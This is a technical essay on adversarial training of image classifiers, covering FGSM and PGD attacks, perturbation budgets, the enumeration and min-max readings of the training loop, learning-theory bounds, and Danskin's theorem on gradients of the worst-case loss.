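# Adversarial training as enumeration of perturbations and as min-max optimisation

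## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and the training loop

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs altered to make the model fail. Researchers developed it because a change to an image too small for a person to notice can switch a neural network's answer. It is described either as working through a list of altered inputs and teaching the model the right answer on each, or as solving an optimisation problem in which the model must do well against the worst alteration allowed. Both descriptions start from the same few definitions and the same short algorithm.

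### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each possible label. These probabilities also depend on the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the answer is when the correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

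Training lowers the loss L by gradient descent. The gradient with respect to the parameters, ∇θL, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the training program moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes while the parameters stay fixed. Ordinary training doesn't use this second gradient, but an attacker can use it to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the classifier fail. Backpropagation, which computes the parameter gradient, can also produce the input gradient with little extra computation.

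### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to show that a very small change to an image can fool a deep network. They started from a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network return that label. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, balancing the size of the change against the loss on the wrong label. The search succeeded reliably, and on some data sets a person could not tell the altered image from the original. Such inputs are now called adversarial examples.

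The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different architecture or training set, so the effect was hard to attribute to a quirk of one model. Random changes of the same size seldom alter the answer. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, this is because zero-mean random noise has, on average, no component along any particular direction, so it mostly misses the directions to which the network is sensitive.

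Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) argue in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that vulnerability to adversarial examples should not have been surprising. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples drawn from the data distribution, which does not account for the loss at deliberately chosen points near those examples.

### What the adversary may do

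Any classifier will fail if an attacker may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Robustness therefore means something only relative to a perturbation set S, the set of all changes δ that the adversary may add to an input. (The "adversary" need not be a person; in training it is a search procedure.) Most work takes S to be a ball of radius ε around zero,

S = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε},

where ε is the budget and ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm the size of δ is its largest single entry, so the adversary may alter every pixel at once, but none by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm the size is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, so a large change to a few pixels uses up what could have gone on small changes to many.

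The standard example is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which gives 3,072 values, each stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. The customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, so each value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Some papers write this as ε = 8, while others rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write ε = 8/255. On the rescaled values, a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has Euclidean length (8/255) × √3072, or about 1.7, so in thousands of dimensions an ℓ∞ ball of small radius contains perturbations with a much larger Euclidean length. Implementations usually also require every value of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

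Any choice of ε needs a justification. Goodfellow and colleagues started from sensor precision. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. A budget of 8/255 is well above that level and relies on the looser argument that people still see the same picture. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that ε also has an upper limit, because an adversary who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into a uniform grey from which no classifier can recover the original class. Norm balls are a convenience, and they do not capture every change that preserves a picture's meaning. The 2018 lecture notes give small rotations, shifts of the image and displaced pixels as examples.

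### Three measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in S; a single δ that changes the answer to a wrong one is enough to lose the point. Robust risk is the corresponding quantity for the loss, averaged over the data distribution D:

R(θ) = E over (x, y) ~ D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

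The maximum inside the brackets is the inner maximisation: hold the model fixed and find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss.

Researchers cannot compute a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by trying every allowed perturbation. Even if pixel changes are limited to whole numbers from −8 to +8, an image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 allowed perturbations, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that input, but a failed attack may have missed a perturbation that would have worked. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower it.

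### One step along the sign of the gradient

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a formula, and the formula comes from a small fact about linear functions. Write g for a fixed vector and ask which δ in the ℓ∞ ball makes g·δ as large as possible. No entry of δ can exceed ε in size, so

g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |gᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁,

and the choice δ = ε·sign(g) reaches the bound, because

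g·(ε·sign(g)) = ε Σ gᵢ·sign(gᵢ) = ε Σ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

Here sign(g) replaces each entry of g by +1 or −1 according to its sign, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The perturbation moves every coordinate as far as the budget allows, in whichever direction increases the loss.

A network's loss is not linear in the input, but close to x a linear function approximates it:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, with g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

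The first term does not depend on δ. The best perturbation for the approximation is therefore δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), and this is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It costs one gradient computation. (For an ℓ2 ball the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself.)

The bound may also explain why tiny changes do so much harm. If g has n entries of average size m, the predicted rise in the loss is εmn, so the same limit on the change to each pixel allows a larger total effect in images with more pixels. In logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, the full set of handwritten digits, the same attack made a maxout network,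 a type of neural network, misclassify 89.4% of its inputs.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart. The two ends lay in different linear regions, and the network was markedly less linear along that line than along random ones. This counts against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear around each input. It also means that the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss at the far edge of the ball. FGSM can still fool these networks, because an attack only has to raise the loss, not maximise it.

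### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with this by looking at the gradient again as it goes. For an ℓ∞ ball it runs as follows.

1. Pick a starting perturbation δ at random inside S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point x + δ.
3. Add α·sign(gradient) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Project back into S: cut any entry of δ above ε down to ε, raise any entry below −ε to −ε, and clip the pixels to their legal range.
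5. Return to item 2, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) performs gradient ascent here, because the adversary is maximising the loss. A single step of size ε from δ = 0 is FGSM. The 2017 paper's CIFAR-10 experiments used 7 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8, which is enough to get from the centre of the ball to its boundary and to change direction on the way. An earlier version, which starts from the clean image instead of a random point, is known as the basic iterative method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, still derives FGSM and PGD as the standard first-order attacks (attacks that use only gradients) in adversarial training.

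PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima over the ball and the ascent may end at a low one. The 2017 results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show how much measured robustness depends on the attack. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, it fell to 56.1% for FGSM, 50.0% for 7-step PGD and 45.8% for 20-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

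### The training loop

Adversarial training puts one of these searches inside ordinary training:

1. Draw a batch of inputs xᵢ with their labels yᵢ.
2. With θ fixed, search for a perturbation δᵢ in S that gives a high loss L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ), for instance by PGD.
3. Update the parameters by a gradient step on the perturbed batch, θ ← θ − η · (average of ∇θL(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)), with the original labels and a small step size η.
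4. Repeat with the next batch.

The labels stay the same because S is supposed to contain only changes that don't affect the correct answer. The search in item 2 starts again each time an image comes up, using the current network, so the list of perturbed inputs changes during training. With 7-step PGD, the search adds seven gradients with respect to the input to each update's one gradient with respect to the parameters, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

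Goodfellow and colleagues' version of the loop used FGSM in item 2 and weighted the losses on the clean and perturbed batches equally. This training reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the test used the same kind of attack as the training. The 2017 paper's version trains on the perturbed batch alone.

### Two ways to read the same loop

The loop's code is the same whether one reads it as a way of enlarging a data set or as a game against an opponent. In the first reading, item 2 creates new examples, item 3 trains on them, and the model improves because it has seen cases that the original data lacked. In the second, the opponent responds to each version of the model with the most damaging perturbation available.

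Both readings appear in the earliest work on adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues trained on a pool of adversarial examples that they kept renewing, and they compared this to hard-negative mining, the practice in computer vision of collecting the cases that the current model gets wrong and training on those. In a single section of their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error and as an adversarial game, and also as hard example mining among noisy copies of the input. They also consider training on all points within the ε box. They summarise the method as finding problematic points and correcting the model at each one.

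The data-set reading became common in surveys and in the background sections of papers on other defences. *Defense-GAN* (2018) describes adversarial training as generating examples with one or more chosen attacks and adding them to the training set. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey, lists it under "Data Augment", the heading for methods that enlarge a training set with modified copies, and describes new examples being added at every step. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) likewise describes feeding perturbed examples back into the training data. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) states the list idea most plainly when it objects that the list is incomplete, because the method cannot represent all possible types of adversarial sample without a great deal of computation.

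The phrase "brute-force adversarial training" comes from Akhtar and Mian (2018), *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. They used it because the method needs extra training and extra data, and did not claim that anyone tries every perturbation. The survey puts the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues under a separate heading, miscellaneous defences, as a study from the perspective of robust optimisation, although the two procedures are nearly the same line by line.

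Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up in the worst case. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and cite two 2015 papers that had already considered a version for neural networks with one-step attacks. They defined the task as minimising robust risk and treated the training loop as a method for solving it. They also interpreted the older practice of replacing each training example with its FGSM version as a simplified form of this problem that treats the loss as linear in the perturbation.

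Writers who start from the worst case also describe adversarial training in terms of data. The 2018 lecture notes derive the loop from robust optimisation and then liken it to data augmentation, except that ordinary augmentation averages over random transformations, whereas adversarial training takes a maximum. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method as a min-max problem and then classifies the attacks inside it as a form of data enhancement.

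Some authors state the min-max view explicitly, but "enumeration view" is a label for ideas scattered across work on augmentation and brute-force training, none of which presents them as a rival theory. The contrast is still useful because a model that has learned a list of perturbations could be right on those and wrong on others in the same set, whereas a model with low robust risk can have few such errors. This raises the question of whether the two views predict different models.

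## Adversarial training as working through a list of perturbations

The enumeration view is best justified when the adversary has a limited number of options. Suppose the perturbation set S contains k changes, δ₁ to δₖ, and the training set contains N labelled images. Adding every change to every image and keeping the original labels gives an ordinary data set of Nk images, on which any training method can run unmodified. A classifier that labels all Nk images correctly is robust on the training images because the new data set includes every allowed perturbation of them, so the argument needs no game or inner maximisation.

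For example, an adversary who may rotate a picture by any whole number of degrees from −10 to 10 has k = 21 options, and a training program can easily go through them all. But making zero errors on the enlarged set of rotated pictures is a demanding condition. If the classifier gets a share p of that set wrong, the errors may all fall on different original images, in which case a share kp of the originals is misclassified under at least one perturbation. With an error rate of 1% on the rotated pictures, robust accuracy can be as low as 79%.

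### How much data a list requires

Robustness on the training images is useful only if it carries over to new ones. Learning theory ties the amount of data this takes to the VC dimension v of the class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, such a class can label M points in at most (eM/v)^v different ways once M is at least v. The enlarged data set has M = Nk points, so

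ln(number of labellings) ≤ v ln(eNk/v) = v ln(eN/v) + v ln k.

The labels on those Nk points determine which of the N images the classifier gets right under all k perturbations. The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of labellings, so a list of k perturbations adds a term in log k rather than a factor of k. Going from one perturbation to a million adds about 14v to the right-hand side.

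This argument covers a single classifier chosen from the class. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, treat mixtures, which choose at random among several classifiers from the class each time they answer. They prove that on the order of k·log k·v/τ² examples are enough for the robust risk measured on the training images to lie within τ of the true robust risk, with high probability and for every mixture at once. The extra factor of k comes from a step in the proof that allows a different classifier at each of the k perturbations, even though the same mixture has to answer all of them. Even so, the theorem improved on an earlier bound that grew as 1/τ⁴ and applied only to finite classes.

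Both bounds grow without limit as k does. For some infinite perturbation sets, this reflects a real obstacle to learning, not a weakness of the proofs. In *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) construct perturbation sets for which no amount of data lets a learner reliably pick a robust linear classifier, even though one exists. They acknowledge that these sets are contrived. For linear classifiers and ordinary Euclidean balls, which are also infinite sets, they cite a result that about d/τ² examples are enough in d dimensions, the same as for learning without an adversary. Whether a learner can cope with an infinite list therefore depends largely on how the perturbations in it relate to the classifiers.

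### Robust classifiers from ordinary learners

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, turned the enlarged data set into an algorithm. They start from an ordinary learner that knows nothing about perturbations. Given enough random examples, it returns, with high probability, a classifier with a low error rate on the distribution that the examples came from. They also assume that some classifier in the target class has zero robust risk. The core of the method is boosting, a standard technique for combining mediocre classifiers into a good one:

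1. Add every allowed perturbation to every training image and give all the resulting images equal weight.
2. Draw a sample according to the weights and run the ordinary learner on it, repeating until it returns a classifier with a weighted error of at most one third.
3. Lower the weight of each perturbed image that this classifier gets right, so that its mistakes count for more in the next draw.
4. After a number of rounds proportional to log(Nk), let all the classifiers vote.

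At the end, at least five ninths of the classifiers label each perturbed image correctly, so a majority vote labels all of them correctly. The vote is therefore robust on the training images, even if no single classifier is.

To get robustness on new images, Montasser and colleagues add a second layer of boosting around this procedure. The outer layer draws small sets of original images and uses the inner procedure to produce a vote that is robust on each set. It then keeps a small random sample of these votes. The final classifier depends on few of the training images but is robust on all of them, and a classifier with both properties must also have low robust risk on new data. The number of training images needed does not depend on k, but it does depend on the dual VC dimension of the class, which can be exponentially larger than v. The number of calls to the ordinary learner grows as (log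 N + log k)².

Some dependence on k is unavoidable for a method of this type. Montasser and colleagues prove that for certain perturbation sets, any such reduction must call some ordinary learner at least log k / log(2/τ) times to bring the robust risk down to τ, unless the training set is enormous. Their proof uses a learner that works through a sequence of classifiers. Each classifier corrects most of its predecessor's mistakes but leaves a fraction of about τ/2 uncorrected. However the reduction weights the data, the learner may advance by only one classifier per call. The adversary needs only one remaining mistake, so the reduction has to eliminate all of them, and going from a number of mistakes proportional to k down to none takes about log k calls.

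The same authors replace the list with a search. They assume an online learner, which updates after each mistake, and an oracle that returns a perturbation the current classifier gets wrong whenever one exists. The numbers of examples, learner calls and oracle calls then do not depend on k. Adversarial training uses PGD in place of the oracle, but PGD can fail to find such a perturbation even when one exists.

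### Counting the perturbations of one image

The lists in these theorems are far too long for any computer to store. For a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the list has k = 17^3072 perturbations, or about 10^3780, before clipping to the legal pixel range removes some. Even if the adversary can use only the corners of the ball, where every value moves by +8 or −8, there are still 2^3072, or about 10^925.

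A training run that passes over the data 200 times with 7-step PGD computes the input gradient at seven perturbed versions of each image on each pass, then updates the parameters on an eighth. Over the whole run, that makes 1,600 perturbations per image, of which only 200 are used in a parameter update. Even if all 1,600 were different corners, the run would have visited only about one corner in 10^922.

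The data requirement and the number of learner calls depend on the natural logarithm of the number of perturbations per image, which is only about 8,700 for 17^3072 perturbations. But the boosting procedure keeps a weight for every perturbed image, and with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images it would need more than 10^3784 weights. By the constants in Montasser and colleagues' analysis, it would also call the ordinary learner about 976,000 times, training a new classifier each time. So the theorems show that a long list of perturbations need not require much more data, but they do not make it possible to go through the list.

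### Covering the ball with fewer entries

A shorter list might do if neighbouring perturbations have similar effects. Suppose every allowed perturbation lies within a distance r of some entry on the list, and suppose the model's loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance between perturbations. Let δ* be the worst allowed perturbation and δᵢ the entry nearest to it. Then

L(θ, x + δ*, y) ≤ L(θ, x + δᵢ, y) + K‖δ* − δᵢ‖ ≤ (largest loss on the list) + Kr.

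A model with a low loss on the whole list therefore has a low worst-case loss, provided that Kr is small.

The length of the list follows from comparing volumes. In d dimensions the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a cube with sides of 2ε, and each entry accounts for a cube with sides of 2r. Filling the large cube takes at least

(2ε)^d / (2r)^d = (ε/r)^d

entries, and a regular grid needs no more than that when ε/r is a whole number. With r = ε a single entry is enough, namely the unperturbed image, and the bound becomes the clean loss plus Kε. Halving the slack to Kε/2 takes 2^d entries, which for CIFAR-10 means 10^925 again, and halving it once more takes about 10^1850. The covering argument is thus of little practical use in either case. If K is small enough for a short list to work, the clean image alone nearly works too, and if K is large, no feasible list brings the slack down.

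The amount of data needed again grows much more slowly with d than the amount of computation. A list of k = (ε/r)^d entries has log k = d log(ε/r), so the data requirement from Sauer's lemma grows roughly as v·d·log(ε/r). Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for an easier problem. They ask the learner only to match the error that the best classifier has against a slightly stronger adversary, which may go a distance γ beyond the original perturbation set. For reasonably smooth decision boundaries, the number of training examples then grows as v·d·log(D/γ)/τ², up to smaller logarithmic terms, where D is the diameter of the perturbation sets. They also show that, for some classes of classifiers, a learner that can only sample from the perturbation set needs on the order of (D/γ)^d samples from it.

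### Surrounding an input

The covering argument assumes nothing about the shape of the decision boundary beyond the constant K. If a linear classifier gives the same label to a set of points surrounding an input, it gives that label to every point in their convex hull, so checking those points checks the whole hull.

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied what margin is guaranteed for every linear classifier that fits the enlarged data. The margin, their measure of robustness, is the smallest Euclidean distance from a training input to the decision boundary. With fewer than d + 1 added points, where d is the input dimension, some classifier that fits the data has a margin of zero. With exactly d + 1 well-placed points, every classifier that fits has the largest margin the data allow. But placing those points requires already knowing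 the maximum-margin boundary, which is what training is meant to find. If the added points must lie within a fixed distance of the training inputs, as in ordinary data augmentation, some data sets need at least as many added points as training points to guarantee any positive margin.

Rajput and colleagues extended the analysis to non-linear classifiers that behave like linear ones at short range, giving one label to the whole region between nearby training points of the same class. For some data sets, guaranteeing any margin then requires about d + 1 list entries per training input, and that number is always enough if the entries are suitably placed. For CIFAR-10 this is about 3,073 entries per image, or 154 million in total, which is feasible, but the guaranteed margin is tiny. The best way to surround a point with d + 1 others at distance r is to put them at the corners of a regular simplex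 (the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron), and the largest ball that fits inside has a radius of only r/d.

### Why random perturbations make poor entries

The easiest way to fill a list is to draw perturbations at random. A linear score shows why this works badly. Let the score add up the d pixel values with weights that are all +w or −w. The worst perturbation pushes each pixel by ε in the harmful direction and changes the score by εwd. A random corner of the ball pushes each pixel up or down with equal probability, so each contributes +εw or −εw to the change. The contributions mostly cancel, and the total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of εw√d. The ratio of the worst change to a typical random one is

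εwd / (εw√d) = √d,

which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. Noise drawn evenly from the range between −ε and ε does worse still, with a ratio of about 96.

Drawing more random corners doesn't help much either. The probability that a random corner produces even half the worst change is at most e^(−d/8), which is below 10^−166 here. The most harmful of 1,600 random corners would typically produce about 6% of the worst change.

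In a 2014 control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on handwritten digits with random noise (ε = 0.25) in place of FGSM perturbations, then attacked the networks with FGSM.

| Training | Error rate on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.4% |
| Random +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Noise drawn evenly from −ε to ε | 90.4% |
| FGSM perturbations | 17.9% |

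Random perturbations within the same budget made almost no difference. The noisy copies came from the same ball as the FGSM examples, so the result depended on which members of the ball the network trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues add that random noise often makes an input easier to classify, in which case the network learns little from it. The experiment is old and used a single weak attack, but *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports a similar result on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Training with even large random perturbations did not significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to attack, and it made them considerably less accurate.

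Rajput and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Suppose the list consists of M random perturbations of length r. With probability at least 1 − q, the margin that the list guarantees is no larger than

r·√((2 ln M + 2 ln(1/q))/d).

For ten million noisy copies in 3,072 dimensions and q = 0.01, this is about 12% of r. The number of copies needed to guarantee a margin close to r grows exponentially with d.

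They also found a way to avoid needing exponentially many copies. Only a small part of a random perturbation's length points towards the boundary, so the noise can be longer than the desired margin by a factor of nearly √d. With noise of that length, about d² noisy copies of each training point guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible margin. If the noise is even slightly longer, copies from one class spill over into the other, and no linear classifier fits the data. For a CIFAR-10-sized input, d² is about 9.4 million copies of each image, and the noise has to go far outside the set of perturbations it is meant to protect against.

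Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on randomly corrupted images and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. This qualifies the case against random noise but does not overturn it. The argument is compatible with the √d calculation, because large random noise will sometimes cross a boundary that is close enough for a small worst-case change to reach. According to Rajput and colleagues, Ford and colleagues' training with Gaussian noise had limited success, which required noise of particularly high variance, much as the linear theory would suggest.

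### Gaps between the training images

Even a complete list of perturbations for every training image would leave gaps, because the adversary perturbs test images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, count training images rather than perturbations per image. They model the images of each class as points on a surface of low dimension s inside the much higher-dimensional space of all possible pixel values. A robust classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around each surface. They model adversarial training as a learner that is correct inside a ball around each training image and may do anything outside the balls.

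In an example with two flat parallel sheets, one for each class, such a learner needs at least 2^(s/2) times as many training images as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. The nearest-neighbour classifier's regions extend outwards from the sheet to include nearby points off it, whereas the balls leave much of the tube uncovered. For a fixed number of training images, the share of the tube that the balls cover shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions outside the surface grows.

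A flat piece of surface with s = 10 dimensions and sides of length 1, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, illustrates the theorem on covering the tube. At most 1,024 balls of radius 1 are needed to cover the piece, but at least 2.7 × 10^13 are needed to cover its tube of radius 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that training inside balls around the data is a poor substitute for training on the whole tube.

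Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the learner may do anything outside the balls. Real networks do not behave arbitrarily there, and the nearest-neighbour classifier in the same paper gets most of its robustness from how it classifies points outside its training set.

### What happens between the entries

Defenders of the enumeration view can answer the complaint that no list of perturbations is long enough by comparing perturbations to photographs. A classifier trained on 50,000 photographs can recognise millions of others, so its training set doesn't need to contain every possible photograph. Similarly, they can argue, training on a few hundred perturbations per image teaches the network a rule that also covers perturbations not on the list.

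The reply is reasonable, but then something other than the list is responsible for part of the robustness. In the covering argument it is the constant K, and in Rajput and colleagues' theorems it is the assumption that the classifier is linear or nearly so at short range. Being right at the entries does not by itself provide either. Take an adversary who can move a single number δ between −1 and 1, a list containing −1, 0 and 1, and a model that is right whenever the score

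f(δ) = 1 − 8δ²(1 − δ²)

is positive. The score is 1 at all three entries, so the model has no error on the list. At δ ≈ 0.71 the score is −1 and the model is wrong. The covering bound permits this, because the score can change by as much as 16 per unit and the largest distance to an entry is 0.5, which leaves a slack of 8.

A new test photograph comes from the same distribution as the training photographs, so a rare type of error stays rare, but an adversary deliberately looks for perturbations that cause errors. If a classifier is wrong on only one allowed perturbation in a billion, random testing will hardly ever reveal the error, but an attack that follows the gradient may find it in a few steps. Ordinary generalisation is about average error, whereas the defender needs the classifier to be right even on the worst perturbation between those on the list.

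A short list of perturbations can work well if it includes the worst one, because the largest loss on the list then equals the largest loss over the whole set, however many other perturbations are missing. For a linear score, the single corner that FGSM returns is enough until the weights change. The attack used to generate the list therefore matters more than the list's length, which leads to predictions about a model that has learned only from a list.

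Such a model will be right at the perturbations it trained on and close to them, out to a distance that depends on how quickly its loss can change. Farther from every entry on the list, it has no guarantee of being right, so a new search of the same ball has a good chance of finding errors. Its robustness will be specific to the attack that produced the entries. For example, a model trained on FGSM corners should resist FGSM but may fail against an attack that stops inside the ball. Experiments can test this with perturbations that training never tried. A model that withstands quite different searches of the same perturbation set must have learned something more general than its list.

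## Adversarial training as a worst-case optimisation problem

The min-max view looks for the parameters that minimise the loss under the worst allowed perturbation of each input, rather than starting from a list of perturbations as the enumeration view does. The training program uses perturbed images only to find that worst case, and can discard each one after use.

### From Wald to neural networks

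Wald wanted a rule for choosing a statistical procedure without knowing the true state of the world. In papers from 1939 and 1945, he studied the procedure whose largest expected loss across all possible states is smallest. In terms of gains instead of losses, this is a maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. Robust optimisation applies the same rule to design and planning. For example, a manufacturer who knows only that demand will fall between two limits can choose the production plan with the best worst-case result within that range.

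*Learning with a Strong Adversary*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues, and *Understanding Adversarial Training*, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, applied the idea to neural networks in 2015, using one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues report that both papers described the inner maximisation as potentially hard to solve, and that Shaham and colleagues tested their networks only against FGSM. *MMA Training* (2018) credits min-max adversarial training to both Huang and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues. The 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues mainly added a many-step search, PGD, and evidence that it works well enough to train on, since runs from different random starts tended to reach similar losses.

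### The formula

Mądry and colleagues put the whole task into one line:

min over θ of E over (x, y) ~ D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Everything after "min over θ" is the robust risk R(θ), the expected worst loss on an image drawn from the data distribution D. The outer minimum is over all parameter settings. Because D is unknown, training replaces the expectation with an average over the training images.

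The order of the minimum, expectation and maximum matters. With the maximum inside the expectation, the adversary sees each image and picks a separate perturbation for it. If the maximum were outside, the adversary would have to use one perturbation for all the images, and the resulting loss could be no larger. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) uses a shared perturbation of this kind in its version of adversarial training. The minimum is outside the maximum because the defender has to fix the parameters before the adversary responds. If the adversary had to move first, the defender could fit the parameters to the known perturbation, and the loss could be no higher.

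Minimising the average loss and minimising the worst-case loss can favour different models. Suppose only two perturbations are allowed. Model A has losses of 0.1 and 1.0 on them, and model B has losses of 0.6 and 0.7. Training on both perturbations with equal weight favours A, whose average loss is 0.55 against B's 0.65. The min-max formula favours B, whose worst loss is 0.7 against A's 1.0.

A low robust risk also guarantees high robust accuracy. If the model picks a wrong label, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The share of inputs that some allowed perturbation can cause the model to misclassify is therefore at most R(θ)/0.69. With a robust risk of 0.07, robust accuracy is at least about 90%.

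The guarantee does not hold in reverse, because a model can have a high cross-entropy loss on an image and still classify it correctly. Cevher (2023) gives an example in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. After one perturbation of a dog picture, the model assigns probabilities of 0.49 to "dog" and 0.51 to "cat". After another, it assigns 0.26 to "dog", 0.24 to "cat" and 0.25 to each of two other classes. An adversary that maximises cross-entropy chooses the second perturbation because its loss is higher (1.35 against 0.71), although the model still classifies that picture as "dog".

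Cevher and his co-workers therefore had the adversary maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score, trying each wrong class in turn. With ten search steps each, their method and ordinary PGD training gave CIFAR-10 networks with nearly equal robustness at their best points in training, 44.3% and 44.4% respectively under a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. By the end of training, robustness had fallen to 44.1% with their method and 42.6% with PGD training. In this comparison, correcting the flaw in cross-entropy did not raise the best robustness, but it reduced the later decline.

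### Why an update at the worst perturbation works

The training loop finds a perturbation δ, treats it as a constant, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. But the worst perturbation depends on θ, so the adversary can choose a different one after the update, and the loop's gradient does not account for this. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this omission in FGSM training. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so differentiating through it gives no information about how the adversary will respond. They tried smoother perturbations that do provide this information, but found them less useful for training.

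A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows that, under certain conditions, the gradient can ignore the adversary's response. For a single image, write

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Assume that S is compact (for a set of perturbations, this means bounded and including its edge), that the loss is differentiable in θ, and that its gradient ∇θL varies continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ\* attains the maximum, then

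∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ\*, y), with δ\* held constant.

The proof traps the change in φ between two bounds. Take any direction h in parameter space and a small step t > 0.

1. After the step, the worst loss is at least the loss on the old perturbation δ\*. Before the step, the two were equal. So φ rises by at least L(θ + th, x + δ\*, y) − L(θ, x + δ\*, y), which is about t·h·∇θL(θ, x + δ\*, y).
2. Let δ′ be the worst perturbation after the step. Before the step, φ was at least as large as the loss on δ′. So φ rises by at most L(θ + th, x + δ′, y) − L(θ, x + δ′, y), or about t·h·∇θL(θ, x + δ′, y).
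3. As t shrinks, δ′ approaches δ\*, because no other perturbation ties with it. The two bounds meet, and φ changes at the rate h·∇θL(θ, x + δ\*, y).
4. Now choose h = −∇θL(θ, x + δ\*, y), the direction of the usual update. The rate becomes minus the squared length of the gradient, which is negative unless the gradient is zero.

A small enough update therefore lowers the worst-case loss even after the adversary responds to it, so the training loop can alternate between an attack and an ordinary training step without differentiating through the attack. The loop averages the update over the images in each batch.

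### Where the conditions fail

Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. For example, many use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume in parameter space and that training will not encounter them in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of the theorem that covers functions with kinks.

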